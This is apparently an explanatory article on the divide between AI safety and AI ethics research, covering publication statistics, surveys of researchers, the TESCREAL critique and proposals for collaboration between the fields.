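| Use automated measurements | 93.8 percent | 68.5 percent |
| Include studies of people | 1.1 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Include audits of systems | 0.4 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3 percent | 77.8 percent |

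Safety overtook ethics in 2025 because safety grew quickly while ethics roughly kept its share. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva concludes that researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias according to who suffers it, not how severe it is.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention such harms. A safety paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. Silva also classified social bias in language models as ethics in most cases, and acknowledges that which field research on race falls under is therefore partly a matter of definition.

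For that reason Silva also checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that filters for toxic text worked badly for speakers of African American English. Although these filters were meant to make models safer, the researchers presented the harm as an ethics problem. This is better evidence of a real boundary, but it does not show who drew it, because ethics researchers also choose their own words.

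The safety papers also contain little about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, deception, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. Most were about interpretability, attacks on models or training models to behave well, rather than speculation about extinction. The count leaves out company reports and blogs, where safety researchers publish much of their work on extreme risks, so it understates their interest in those risks.

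### What researchers say about each other

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and had a weaker preference than social researchers for studying people over running automated tests. But the groups largely agreed on the seriousness of the four risks described in the survey, which included human extinction and biased decisions. The researchers in this sample were therefore divided mainly over methods.

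Cost is one reason the two fields separated. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people after losing a grant. Reputation is another reason. A woman working on theory avoided studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so their sample probably leaves out the most hostile people on both sides. Even there, one interviewee felt that safety dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought that year's attempts to bridge the two fields had been superficial.

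### The dispute over AGI's origins

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the ideas behind the search for AGI. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements inspired both the people trying to build AGI and the people warning about it, and that the movements' ideas about intelligence and human improvement descend from eugenics. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

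Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine for a particular purpose. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres advised researchers to build systems for limited tasks instead. Safety researchers who worry about how systems behave in unfamiliar situations have reason to agree with much of this.

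The historical argument is less convincing as a guide to present risks. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, which fairness researchers use. Hinton and Bengio, who did not come to AI through any of the seven movements, now also fear losing control of it. People within the movements disagree about whether anyone should build AGI at all. The history is more useful for explaining why safety researchers trusted and funded one another, and why their idea of "humanity" might leave out many people's concerns.

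The quarrel was bitter partly because of earlier events. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. When a journalist asked Hinton in 2023 about the risks she had described, he answered that machines replacing people was a more serious threat than discrimination. When the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of a pause, Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors publicly objected that the letter ignored present harms. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless treat support for the pause as common ground between the fields.

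Definitions also matter outside universities. Silva points out that most leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set the conditions for stopping or restricting a model, do not include discrimination as one of those conditions. The chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

### Proposals for working together

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the future of AI at Cambridge, called the division a mistake in 2019. They argued that decisions about present systems, including how to regulate them and how much companies cooperate, would affect what people could do about more powerful ones.

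In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone blamed part of the dispute on the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which mix up four separate questions: how capable the systems are, when their effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. Someone can give a "near-term" answer to one question and a "long-term" answer to another.

| Example | Systems | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
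|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects qualified women | Today's | Immediate | Well documented | Many individuals |
| Cameras help a government stay in power for good | Today's | Lasting decades | Uncertain | A whole country |
| Nobody can switch off a very capable machine | Future | Unknown | Speculative | Possibly everyone |

The second example interests people in both fields and fits neither of the old labels. But clearer labels cannot settle a disagreement about money, or about whether a small chance of extinction matters more than an injustice that is certain.

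Roytburg and Miller suggest more practical steps, such as tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats groups equally, and conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also recommend using interpretability to audit systems for bias, much as Karvonen and Marks did with models' hiring decisions. That project did not require anyone to change their views on superintelligence. Fewer people support full unification, and one person whom Bo and colleagues interviewed warned against expecting the fields to "flatten their differences completely".
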